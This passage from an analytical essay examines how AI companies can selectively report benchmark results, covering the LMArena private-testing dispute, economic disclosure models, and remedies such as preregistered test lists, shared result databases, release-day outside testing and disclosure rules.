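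LMArena's operators rejected most of the criticism. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and argues that it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the variants differ in quality, a number that Singh and colleagues chose. It also argues that the simulation mixes up luck with real differences between variants, and that helping a company find its best version is part of what a benchmark is for.

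A rough calculation supports LMArena's estimate of the gain from luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about six points. The highest-rated of 50 equally good variants should be rated about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. With fewer votes, the gain is larger. If the margins of error in the experiment are 95% intervals, the highest-rated of 27 identical variants would be rated about 20 points too high.

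If the variants really differ and a company picks the one that voters on one site like best, its high rating is genuine and new votes won't remove it. But a rival that submitted only one version had no such choice and may have ranked lower even if its models were better on average. Singh and colleagues also point out that the version on the leaderboard wasn't guaranteed to be the one customers could use.

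The two sides also disagree about whether the site favoured large companies. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic groups and concluded that only some developers knew they could test privately. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the critics work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena runs it.

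LMArena has since changed its rules. Its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) treats a rating as "provisional" if the company tested more than 10 variants at once, until the released model has received 2,000 new votes. This removes most of the effect of luck, but companies can still test many variants, choose among them, and keep the other ratings private.

This evidence from chat ratings shows that large AI companies run many tests that they don't publish. A company could do the same with Codeforces ratings and publish only the best one, since it runs the test in private and single-contest ratings vary by hundreds of points. Nobody has shown that a company ran a programming contest on 27 versions of a model and published the best result.

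### Test lists announced in advance

Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every result, including those of private variants, and limit each company to about three variants at a time. A company could make a similar commitment for its launch table by announcing, before it tests a model, which benchmarks it will report. In Dye's model, this would raise q to 1 for every test on the list, so readers could safely treat a missing score as a bad one. In the selection example, reporting all 20 tests would remove the false lead, but a company that could drop any four would still show a false lead of 0.33 standard deviations.

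A company might gain from committing in advance to what it will reveal. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) considers a manager who secretly chooses between a project worth 4 for certain and one worth either 0 or 6 with equal probability. The manager may later get proof of the outcome, and can show it or hide it. If investors expect the safe project, the manager does better by taking the risky one, showing a 6 and hiding a 0. Investors work this out and lower their expectations. When the manager gets proof no more than half the time, the manager always takes the risky project and ends up with an average of 3 instead of 4. With a fixed rule on what to reveal, the manager would choose the safe project. An AI company that can leave out its bad results may likewise be tempted to use training methods that produce a few very high scores rather than reliable all-round ability.

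The list would also have to specify the harness, the number of attempts, the reasoning effort and how many runs the company will average. Otherwise, the company could report every promised benchmark but still choose the best of several scores on each.

Fixed lists of tests go out of date quickly. One written at the start of 2026 would probably have included SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI rejected in February, and might have included an early version of Terminal-Bench that by September no longer separated the best models. A company could handle this by publishing a final score and a reason whenever it drops a test. This is easier with contests, because a company can commit to a rule instead of a set of problems. For example, it could promise to report every Division 1 round on Codeforces from the three months before launch. The problems would then always be recent, and the company would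 have no say in which ones were included.

Developers can also use a public list to decide what to train for. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of prompts similar to those on Chatbot Arena. Raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. LMArena objects that the result doesn't show what would happen on the live site, because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge. The experiment still suggests that developers could train for any fixed test whose style they know in advance. New contest problems protect against memorised answers, but a company can still train heavily on contest problems at the expense of other skills.

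### Shared records

*Every Eval Ever* is a public database that stores test results in a common format. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) report that it covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record identifies who ran the test, whether that was the model's developer or an outsider, and which settings they used. If a setting is unknown, the record marks it as missing instead of filling in a default. These details matter because the same model can get very different scores under one benchmark name. Meta's LLaMA 65B had published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 because the testing software differed.

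Contributors can't alter a record once the database has accepted it. They can only add a visible correction or retraction, so a company couldn't quietly replace an old score with a better one. If a company changed a rating without explanation, as OpenAI did with o1's Codeforces rating, readers could compare the old and new records.

The database accepts incomplete records, so it can include old results that a stricter standard would exclude. But submission is voluntary, so the database can't show whether a company ran a test and hid the score. In Dye's model, the database leaves q unchanged. Readers can still see when a company reported a contest for five models in a row and then stopped, which helps them estimate q.

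*Evaluation Cards*, which draws on the same database, has a similar limit. Reuel and colleagues expected few people to fill in extra forms, so they included only information that testers are likely to publish anyway. They leave promises made before a test to separate preregistration systems, where researchers file their plans in advance. The cards would work best alongside the kind of test lists described above, because readers could then compare what a company promised with what it reported.

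### Outside testing on release day

An outside tester can publish a score that a company left out, even if the company objects. Suppose a tester publishes the scores of half of all new AI models, chosen without regard to how well they did. In Dye's model, a company's cutoff stays the same, because its decision to publish matters only when the tester publishes nothing. The tester therefore reveals half of the scores that companies would have hidden. With q at 0.8, the share of all AI models with a hidden score falls from about 25% to 12%.

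Outside tests could also teach readers to be more suspicious when a company leaves out a result. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, people learned to interpret missing information when they found out the truth immediately and repeatedly. An outside score published on launch day would give readers that kind of feedback, but one published weeks later would reach far fewer of them.

Rivals already do some of this testing, as when Google ran Claude Opus 4.6 on Codeforces, but they also have reasons to publish selectively. Ben-Porath and colleagues also study a manager whose challenger prefers to reveal bad outcomes. The manager still takes too much risk if the manager is more likely than the challenger to have proof of the outcome, and becomes too cautious if the challenger is more likely to have it. The manager's choice is efficient only when both are equally likely to have proof. A neutral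 tester who publishes every result avoids this problem.

Testing on release day normally requires access before release, which gives the company some control. If the company can see the score and withdraw, outside testing becomes the private testing that Singh and colleagues criticised. The tester therefore needs an agreement to publish the result, whatever it is. Cost is a smaller obstacle for contests than for long software projects, since contest programs are short and a computer can grade them. But the tester must still choose a harness and a number of attempts, and a company that dislikes the result can blame those choices.

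### Disclosure rules

According to Chae and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act already require developers to disclose safety risks. The requirements mainly apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations in Europe and 10^26 in California. An ordinary contest rating measures ability rather than safety risk, so on this description neither law would oblige a company to put one in its launch table. Laws against false advertising don't help either, because a company that publishes only true scores and omits the rest has made no false statement. Grossman and Milgrom both assume a ban on lying, and their models produce full disclosure only because buyers are suspicious of sellers who stay silent.

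A law could list the benchmarks that every company must report, but legislators would struggle to keep up with tests that become useless within months. A lighter rule would require a company to name every public benchmark it ran on the released model, with or without the scores. Readers would then know whether a company had withheld a score or never run the test, which outsiders in Dye's model can't tell. The rule would place almost no burden on the company, and one that considered contests irrelevant could say so beside the name.

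Such a rule might lead companies to run fewer tests. Jin and colleagues mention earlier economic work in which sellers avoid measuring quality so that nobody can later demand the result. A company that expected a poor Codeforces rating could choose not to calculate one. For contests, skipping the calculation would achieve little as long as customers can use the model, because anyone with an account can give it last week's problems.
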